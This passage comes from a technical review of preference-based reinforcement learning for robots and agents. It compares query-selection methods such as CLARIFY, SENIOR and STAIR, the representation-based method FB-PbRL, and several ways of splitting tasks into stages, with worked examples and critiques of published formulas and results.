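The expected share of clear answers rises from 49% to 70%. Some pairs at medium and short distances remain. From all the remaining pairs, the program picks those with the highest ensemble disagreement.

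Mu and colleagues tested CLARIFY with a scripted teacher that declines to choose when two clips have similar total rewards. They compared it with OPRL, which selects queries by disagreement alone, and with MR, a plain reward model for which they describe no special selection rule. On a dial-turning task, the teacher gave clear answers to 76% of CLARIFY's queries, 47% of MR's and 32% of OPRL's. On a hammering task, the shares were 63%, 50% and 13%. This is good evidence that sampling by disagreement tends to select near-ties.

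Yet OPRL learned better policies than MR. In the main comparison, it got fewer clear answers but turned the dial in 57% of attempts, against 14% for MR. The size of that lead is doubtful, because MR succeeded in 50% to 59% of attempts at the same task in a separate test of different query budgets. But MR did no better than OPRL on any of the four tasks for which Mu and colleagues report the share of clear answers, so clear answers aren't necessarily useful.

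When Mu and colleagues replaced CLARIFY's selection rule with one that took pairs at the distances most likely to give clear answers, its success rate fell from 78% to 61% on the dial task and from 68% to 49% on the block task. They suspect that the replacement rule selects pairs that are too similar to one another, so the teacher keeps answering much the same question.

They also trained agents on real human answers, which Luan and colleagues never did with STAIR. On a walking task with 100 answers per run, CLARIFY achieved an average return of 421, compared with 266 for OPRL. People gave clear answers to 63% of CLARIFY's queries and 53% of OPRL's, and their choices matched the true reward 87% of the time with CLARIFY and 67% with OPRL. Each method had only three runs, but the gap in accuracy is large.

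### Clips with visible movement

SENIOR selects pairs of clips based directly on how the robot moves. For each clip, it estimates how densely the gripper's positions cluster. The density is lower when the arm travels than when it hovers in one place. From a random batch of pairs, SENIOR keeps the 30% with the most movement. It then finds the main direction of movement in each clip and selects the pairs whose two clips differ most in direction.

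The direction comes from principal component analysis, which finds the line along which the positions vary most. This line has no forward end, so the calculation can give it either sign. Ni and colleagues prefer pairs with a low cosine similarity, which runs from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions. If two nearly identical reaches get opposite signs, they score close to −1 and look like an ideal pair. Taking the absolute value of the similarity would fix this, but Ni and colleagues don't describe doing so.

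SENIOR also changes what the agent explores by giving it a bonus reward for gripper positions that are common in the teacher's preference data but rare in the agent's own experience. The bonus shrinks over time. On six MetaWorld tasks with 250 to 1,000 answers from a scripted teacher, adding SENIOR raised the average success rate from 53% to 86% for PEBBLE and from 54% to 97% for MRN. When Ni and colleagues removed the exploration bonus, choosing pairs by movement still beat plain MRN, so the selection rule contributes to the improvement.

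As with STAIR, that contribution can't come from easier questions, because a program answered them. Ni and colleagues report no test of whether people find SENIOR's pairs easier to judge. Easier pairs would matter, since performance dropped sharply on two tasks when one answer in ten was wrong. The policies transferred well to a real robot arm, which opened a door in 85% of 20 trials, against 55% for the best competing method, but they too were learned from a scripted teacher's answers.

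### Two pulls, or a pull and a reach?

In the example of the arm that opens a window, a steady pull earns a reward of 8, a jerky pull earns 6 and a direct reach earns 3. STAIR would favor comparing the two pulls, because they start and end in similar situations. SENIOR would favor comparing a pull with a reach, because the two pulls move along the same line. CLARIFY would probably also favor comparing a pull with a reach, since the steady pull and the reach differ in reward by 5, while the two pulls differ by only 2.

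A teacher who follows the Bradley-Terry formula chooses wrongly between the two pulls 12% of the time and between the pull and the reach less than 1% of the time. If the teacher declines to choose whenever the difference is below 3, the question about the two pulls produces no preference. But the reliable answer about the pull and the reach doesn't show the arm how to pull. The methods in this section are mainly meant to get correct answers, while stage alignment is meant to get answers that help the agent choose its next action.

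These aims conflict only if "different" has to mean "from different parts of the task". An arm that pulls steadily and an arm that loses its grip halfway are in the same stage, yet anyone can see which is doing better. A program could look for such pairs by combining STAIR's alignment factor with S-EPOA's reward factor. With made-up values for the stage distance $d$ and the predicted reward gap $g$, and equal disagreement about every pair, the scores would be:

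| Pair | $d$ | $g$ | $(2-d)(1+g)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| two nearly identical pulls | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2.00 |
| a steady pull and a pull that slips | 0.2 | 0.60 | 2.88 |
| a steady pull and a reach | 0.8 | 0.90 | 2.28 |

Ranking pairs by alignment alone would put the two identical pulls first, and ranking them by reward gap alone would put the pull and the reach first. Ranking by both favours the pair that is easy to judge and useful.

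STAIR's score has no factor for how easily people can tell two clips apart, and both of its factors can favor clips that are hard to distinguish. Suitable pairs do exist, such as STAIR's query about two ways of closing a window. Luan and colleagues didn't compare STAIR with S-EPOA, although the same four researchers worked on STAIR, S-EPOA and CLARIFY.

A combined score would depend on the learned reward model for the reward gap, and that model is unreliable early in training, particularly for differences between stages. Filtering by temporal distance first and then ranking by reward gap would reduce this problem. Once the arm pulls well, the remaining choices are between good pulls and slightly better ones, and a score that favors large gaps would tend to pass over them. The reward gap should therefore probably count for less as the agent improves. CLARIFY's option to decline a question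 would also help, because it would show when the questions have become too fine for the teacher.

### Putting the preference into the representation

Choosing better questions can reduce the number of answers a learner needs. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, instead try to learn more from the answers available. Their method, FB-PbRL, works offline and first uses recordings without rewards or preferences to learn how states lead to one another.

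It does this with two networks, called forward and backward. For an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the policy for task $z$, their product estimates how often the agent will later visit state $s'$, with later visits counting less:

$$M(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s').$$

The value of the action is the sum of these visits, each multiplied by the reward in that state. The networks are set up so that this value equals $F(s,a,z)^\top z$, where $z$ is a list of numbers that describes the task. During pre-training, the program learns a policy for many values of $z$. Afterwards, it needs the teacher's answers only to identify the right $z$.

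To find it, the program averages $B$ over the steps of each clip, giving $b_1$ for the preferred clip and $b_0$ for the other. It then adjusts $z$ to make the teacher's choices more probable under

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_0) = \frac{e^{z^\top b_1}}{e^{z^\top b_1} + e^{z^\top b_0}}.$$

Suppose $b_1$ is (0.2, 0.8) and $b_0$ is (0.7, 0.3). With $z$ at (1, 0), the teacher's choice has a probability of 0.38. Changing $z$ to (0, 1) raises that probability to 0.62. If $B$ stays fixed, this search has no false local optima. The full method also adjusts the two networks as it searches.

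In effect, $z^\top B(s)$ is a reward for each state and the formula is the Bradley-Terry model again, although Yang and colleagues say that their method avoids a reward model. However, the answers mainly have to determine the few hundred numbers in $z$, instead of training a whole reward network from scratch.

The table shows average returns with 2,000 answers from a scripted teacher. "Reward network" is a version that uses the same pre-training but fits an ordinary reward model to the answers:

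| Simulated body | CLARIFY | Best other rival | Reward network | FB-PbRL, search only | FB-PbRL, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 272 | 313 | 537 | 424 | 622 |
| Walker | 249 | 254 | 601 | 533 | 763 |
| four legs | 603 | 631 | 714 | 663 | 847 |
| point in a maze | 318 | 338 | – | 69 | 571 |

(The 424 is the mean of the four published task results. The published average, 345, doesn't match them.)

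FB-PbRL drew its pairs at random, while CLARIFY selected its pairs, so choosing pairs carefully mattered less here than good pre-training. Pre-training also explains much of FB-PbRL's lead. On Cheetah and Walker, the version with an ordinary reward network achieves about two-thirds of the full method's gain over the best competing method.

The results also depend on the recordings, which come from a program that explored without a set task. CLARIFY earned only 214 on the Walker's walking task with these recordings, while Mu and colleagues report about 800 on the same task in their own experiments with other recordings. FB-PbRL may therefore be better mainly at learning from poor data. It still needs data that cover the task, and its return was only 6 in a corner of the maze that the recordings rarely reach.

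FB-PbRL still performs well with few answers. Cutting the number from 2,000 to 200 reduced its returns on the four-legged tasks by about 10%. Its advantage is less consistent with human answers. It succeeded 71% of the time at pressing a button with a robot arm, compared with 70% for the best rival. On two tasks with a robot hand turning a pen, it scored 89 against 75 on one and 70 against 76 on the other.

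FB-PbRL doesn't choose queries, so a program could combine it with STAIR's query selection. The combination might not need a separate distance network, because the forward and backward networks already estimate the visits that the successor distance compares. But their estimates for rarely connected states can be zero or negative, which leaves the logarithm in that distance undefined. This affects pairs of states on either side of a hard grasp, where STAIR most needs a reliable distance.

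## What is gained by marking stages explicitly?

If each step of an attempt were labeled by stage, a program could avoid pairing clips of reaching with clips of pulling, without estimating the distance between them. It could also control how many questions each stage gets. Clips of a short stage such as grasping are rare, and without stage labels STAIR can't make sure that the teacher compares any. With labels, a program could, for example, set aside 200 of 2,000 questions for grasping, and a few more for comparing each stage with the next so that the agent learns to advance to the next stage.

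A method needs a source for those names, though. Several recent methods mark stages, with human input ranging from hand-written rules to none. Most use the marks to shape a reward or select training data, and none uses them to choose questions for a human teacher.

### Rules written by hand

Xu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *STARE-VLA*, define stages by geometric rules. Their robots run vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. For moving an object to a target, the rules are:

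- Reaching ends when the gripper touches the object.
- Grasping ends when the arm has lifted the object above a small height.
- Transport ends when the object is within a set distance of the target.
- Placing ends when the arm has let go and the object stays in the target area.

Other tasks need their own rules. Standing a peg upright, for example, consists of reaching, grasping, lifting and turning. Each stage also has a cost, which is lower for better behaviour. For reaching, the cost is the average distance between the gripper and the object.

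Training uses pairs of attempts at the same instruction, one successful and one failed. The program treats the successful attempt as better in every stage it compares, so nobody judges the stages individually. It compares a stage only if the previous one succeeded. If the arm misses the object, for example, the program compares the grasp but not the transport.

For stage $k$, the loss is

$$L_k = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\hat q_k^{+} - \hat q_k^{-}]\big), \qquad \hat q_k = q_k - \lambda \ell_k,$$

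where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, plus and minus mark the successful and failed attempts, $\ell_k$ is the stage's cost, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are constants. The term $q_k$ measures how much more likely the policy has become to take the recorded actions since training began. If it is now 10% more likely to take each of them, $q_k$ is $\log 1.1$, or 0.095. The formula is the Bradley-Terry model with $\beta \hat q_k$ in place of a sum of rewards, so the policy learns from preferences without a reward model. This approach is called direct preference optimization, or DPO. The full loss averages over the stages.

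Xu and colleagues say that the costs direct training towards the stages in which the two attempts differ most. The printed formula does something else. The costs come from recorded attempts, so training can't change them, and they affect only how strongly the loss pushes the policy towards the successful attempt. With $\beta$ and $\lambda$ both 1 and an untrained policy, for which both $q_k$ are zero, the strength of the push is:

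| Cost, successful attempt | Cost, failed attempt | $\hat q_k^{+} - \hat q_k^{-}$ | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | 0.88 |

The loss pushes the policy toward the successful attempt least where that attempt was clearly better and most where it was worse. A successful attempt can include a clumsy reach, and the loss would train the policy hardest to copy that reach. Reversing the sign of the cost term would make the loss match the description, and the actual code may do that.

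The headline results, 98.0% success on the SimplerEnv tasks and 96.4% on the ManiSkill3 tasks, come from a pipeline with three steps. The model first imitates demonstrations, then learns from the stage-wise preferences, and finally practises by reinforcement learning with a stage-based reward. The table shows what the preference step achieves before any reinforcement learning, for two different models. "Whole attempts" is GRAPE, an earlier method that compares complete attempts:

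| Model and tasks | Imitation only (%) | Whole attempts (%) | Stage by stage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, SimplerEnv | 41.7 | 43.9 | 51.6 |
| Pi0.5, SimplerEnv | 57.1 | 53.6 | 60.5 |
| OpenVLA, ManiSkill3 | 15.0 | 18.0 | 20.8 |
| Pi0.5, ManiSkill3 | 24.6 | 22.6 | 27.7 |

(The 24.6 is the mean of the four published task results. The published average, 25.6, doesn't match them.)

Comparing attempts stage by stage did better in all four cases, by 3 to 8 percentage points. In the first row, about two-thirds of the gain comes from one task, stacking one block on another, where success rose from 23% to 44%. With 300 test attempts per task, the smallest of the four gains could easily be due to chance. The stage-wise version also adds the costs, so these results don't show whether splitting the attempts alone would have helped.

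Stages made a bigger difference as a source of reward. On ManiSkill3, reinforcement learning without stages took OpenVLA to 70.5%, and adding the stage-based reward took it to 93.4%. Including the preference step added another 3 points. However, the stage-based reward does more than mark stages, because it also gives the arm credit for each bit of progress within them.

### Stages marked by people

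Geometric rules are hard to write for a crumpled T-shirt. For *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) had people watch videos of a robot folding shirts and mark where each part of the task began and ended. They divided the task into five parts in one set of 500 demonstrations and eight parts in another of 200.

Marking stages explicitly corrects errors in progress labels. These labels often come from a frame's position in the video, so the middle frame gets 0.5. Chen and colleagues point out that a fully flattened shirt can then get any value from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on how long the flattening and folding took. STAIR's Timestep variant has the same weakness.

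SARM gives each part of the task a fixed share of the progress, equal to the average share of the total time that part takes. In the five-part version, grabbing the shirt and moving it to the centre count for 5% each, flattening 25%, folding 55% and putting it away 10%. Progress is therefore always 0.35 when the robot has just flattened the shirt, and 0.625 when it is halfway through folding. Within a part, progress increases with time, so a pause in the middle of folding still counts as progress.

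One network learns from these labels to recognise the stage, and another learns to estimate the progress within it. Chen and colleagues tested SARM on 36 attempts by a real robot, of which a third succeeded, a third partly succeeded and a third failed. SARM sorted 35 correctly, compared with 27 for ReWiND, which learns from frame positions.

SARM uses its progress estimates to weight each moment of a demonstration when a policy imitates it, rather than to compare clips. If progress rises quickly over the next 25 actions, the moment gets full weight, and if it falls, the moment gets none. A policy trained this way folded a flat shirt in 10 of 12 attempts and a crumpled one in 8 of 12. With ReWiND's estimates, the numbers were 6 and 3, and with equal weights they were 1 and 0. Twelve attempts are few, but the gap between SARM's weights and equal weights is too large to be chance.

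The stage classifier could also help choose questions for a teacher, since it can identify the stage of any clip from its images. The effort of marking stages might outweigh the benefit. If the 500 demonstrations lasted two minutes each, watching them once would take about 17 hours. In that time, the contractors in Christiano and colleagues' experiments could have answered at least 12,000 preference questions, more than STAIR's budget for most tasks. Marking would be worth the effort mainly if many later tasks could reuse the marks.

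### Boundaries from a learned reward

Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues (2026), in *GORDON*, get boundaries from unmarked videos of successful demonstrations:

1. The program describes each frame by the objects in it and the distances between them, leaving out the robot.
2. It trains a network to give similar representations to frames from the same point of the task in different demonstrations.
3. It measures how far each frame's representation is from the average final one. The smaller this distance, the higher the reward.
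4. It places a boundary wherever the slope of the reward changes sharply over the course of a demonstration.
5. It trains a separate reward and policy for each segment and runs the policies in order.

When a robot puts two shoes in a box, for example, the reward jumps as the box opens and again as each shoe goes in. The number of segments isn't fixed in advance, but it still depends on how sharp a change in reward has to be to count as a boundary.

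Any graded measure that changes abruptly between stages can provide boundaries of this kind. STAIR's distance stops changing abruptly once the agent moves between stages easily, whereas GORDON's reward depends on the objects, not the agent's skill. In the window task, GORDON's reward would stay flat while the arm reached for the handle and start rising when the window moved, so it would probably mark the boundary. However, because it leaves out the robot, it wouldn't distinguish a direct reach from a roundabout one.

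Protopapa and colleagues show graphs for three tasks, with the boundaries close to the true ends of the subtasks, but they don't quantify the error. With 25 demonstrations per task and object positions from the simulator, the resulting policies completed four long tasks in 74.4% of attempts on average.

Their results with hand-written rewards are more direct evidence that dividing a task helps. A policy trained on one reward for the whole task never completed any of the four tasks, while policies trained on separate rewards for hand-marked subtasks completed them 49.0% of the time. Part of this gain may come from a motion planner that repositions the arm between subtasks, which the single policy did not use.

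GORDON's lead over the hand-marked version is harder to attribute to better boundaries, because GORDON also uses a learned bonus for finishing each subtask. Without any bonus, its combined policy never got both shoes into the box. A version that cut the demonstrations into equal lengths would show how much the position of the boundaries matters, but Protopapa and colleagues don't report one.

### When the current state isn't enough

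A warehouse robot that alternates between a pickup point and a drop-off point can pass through the same place on the way to each. If its state is only its position, STAIR's distance between those two moments is zero, even though the robot should do different things next. Telling them apart requires memory of where the robot has been.

A reward machine is a compact description of that memory. It consists of a few nodes, such as "go to pickup" and "go to drop-off", and events that move the task from one node to another. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) infers the nodes and events from an expert's behaviour. If the expert acts differently in the same place after two histories, those histories must have led to different nodes. A program collects many such pairs and searches for a machine in which the histories in each pair lead to different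 nodes. In two tasks on a 4-by-4 grid, it found the correct machine apart from the names of its parts. It also identified the squares that were the pickup point, the drop-off point and a danger zone.

People don't have to name any stages for this, but the method needs a great deal of other information:

- a complete model of how actions change the state
- an upper limit on the number of nodes
- the expert's probability of taking each action after every possible history, up to a certain length.

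Shehab and colleagues prove that, for $|S|$ states and at most $u$ nodes, histories longer than $|S|u^2$ steps can't rule out any more machines. With 16 squares and four nodes, that limit is 256 steps. In practice nine steps were enough, but even at that length the patrol task, in which the robot visits four rooms in order, produced about 414 million pairs of histories.

A more selective version chooses pairs on which about half of the remaining candidate machines disagree, much as ensemble disagreement is used to choose preference questions. It needed only 292,000 pairs and halved the running time to about an hour. The method is still far from usable on a robot arm, whose continuous state almost never repeats exactly. Shehab and colleagues describe it as a foundation and leave to future work the problem of estimating the expert's probabilities from a limited number of attempts.

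### Splitting the work of language-model agents

Language models can act as agents too, for example by typing commands in a simulated house. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) splits expert trajectories from such tasks into groups of actions, such as going to the fridge, opening it and taking an apple. It tests four ways of splitting them: into a fixed number of groups, into groups of a fixed size, at points where the policy's next action is uncertain, and into subtasks identified by another language model.

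For each group of the expert's actions, HPL returns to the point where the group began and has a less skilled agent take the same number of actions. HPL treats the expert's version as the better one. Both versions start from exactly the same situation, which STAIR can only approximate because it pairs clips from existing attempts.

HPL then estimates how much better the expert's version is by letting the less skilled agent finish the task several times from the end of each version. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time after the expert's actions and 30% after its own, the gap is 0.5. When the only reward comes at the end of the task, this gap is the difference in regret between the two versions, except that the less skilled agent finishes the task instead of the best possible one. Training begins with short groups and large gaps. Gao and colleagues report better results than existing methods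 on three benchmarks, but HPL also learns from whole attempts and single steps, so those results don't isolate the effect of the groups.

Segments of equal length fit stages poorly. If the less skilled agent needs four actions to get the apple, its group of three actions ends with the apple still in the fridge. *SDPO* (2025), a similar method for dialogue, also requires segments of equal length, and its developers know of no theory that covers unequal ones. Xu and colleagues compare stages of different lengths anyway, by averaging over the steps in each.

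When a language model splits a task into stages, its instructions can also influence how many it finds. *HISR* (2026), which assigns rewards to segments of household tasks, instructs the model to produce at least four segments whenever possible.

In *Trajectories That Segment Themselves* (Wei, 2026), a coding agent marks its own stages by stating what it thinks is causing a bug. Each stage lasts until the agent states a new explanation. These statements make up about 10% of the agent's text. They seem to reflect real changes in its behaviour, because an annotator who couldn't see them located 24 of 40 boundaries, whereas random guesses would have found about 11 or 12.

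Yet training on these stages changed very little. Wei trained the model on 2,551 pairs, each comparing two explanations the agent could pursue next from the same point. On 91 deliberately difficult test questions, the model made the same choices as before training. On 60 questions built like the training pairs, it changed four answers, all from wrong to right. Wei suspects that the pairs were too alike, since 1,825 of them came from the same kind of generator. The usefulness of comparisons therefore depends on what the program compares within each stage, as well as on accurate boundaries.

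### Loops, skipped steps and several orders

Luan and colleagues' formal model has one chain of stages with no way back. The table shows how far the other methods depart from it. "Possible" means that a method's design allows for something its developers didn't test:

| Method | Needs successful demonstrations? | Loops | Skipped steps | Several orders | Use of the stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
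| Xu and colleagues | yes, and failed attempts | no rule for going back | no | no | restrict comparisons, shape reward |
| Chen and colleagues | yes, without serious mistakes | partly | one optional step | no | weight demonstrations |
| Protopapa and colleagues | yes | no | no | no | separate rewards and policies |
| Shehab and colleagues | an expert's policy | yes | possible | possible | describe the task |
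| Gao and colleagues | yes | possible | possible | possible | restrict comparisons |
| Wei | no, but a reviewer model may see the correct fix | yes | yes | yes | restrict comparisons |

SARM's annotators discarded any demonstration that lacked part of the sequence, so its training data contains few examples of a robot losing progress. To compensate, Chen and colleagues add reversed frames to the training videos. Without the reversed frames, SARM sorted only 30 of the 36 shirt-folding attempts correctly. Chen and colleagues also tested SARM on unloading up to eight dishes in a row, with an optional handover from one arm to the other. Its estimates stayed steady, although the published formula gives each part of the task only one place in the sequence and doesn't cover what happens when the second dish begins.

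The two methods that compare alternatives from the same point avoid most of these difficulties. They don't require matching stages across attempts, so the attempts can follow different orders. But the program has to be able to return to that point, which is easy in a simulator or a text environment and hard when a real robot is partway through folding a shirt.

Matching stages across attempts is harder when a task allows several orders. For example, a robot packing two shoes in a box may have packed only the left shoe in one attempt and only the right in another. If it never takes a shoe out, it can't get from one situation to the other, so STAIR's exact distance between them is infinite, even though each has one shoe left to pack. A rule based on the number of shoes in the box would put both situations in the same stage, while a reward machine could give each its own node. Keeping them separate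 may well be right for choosing questions, because comparing placing the left shoe with placing the right one teaches the robot little about how to place either.
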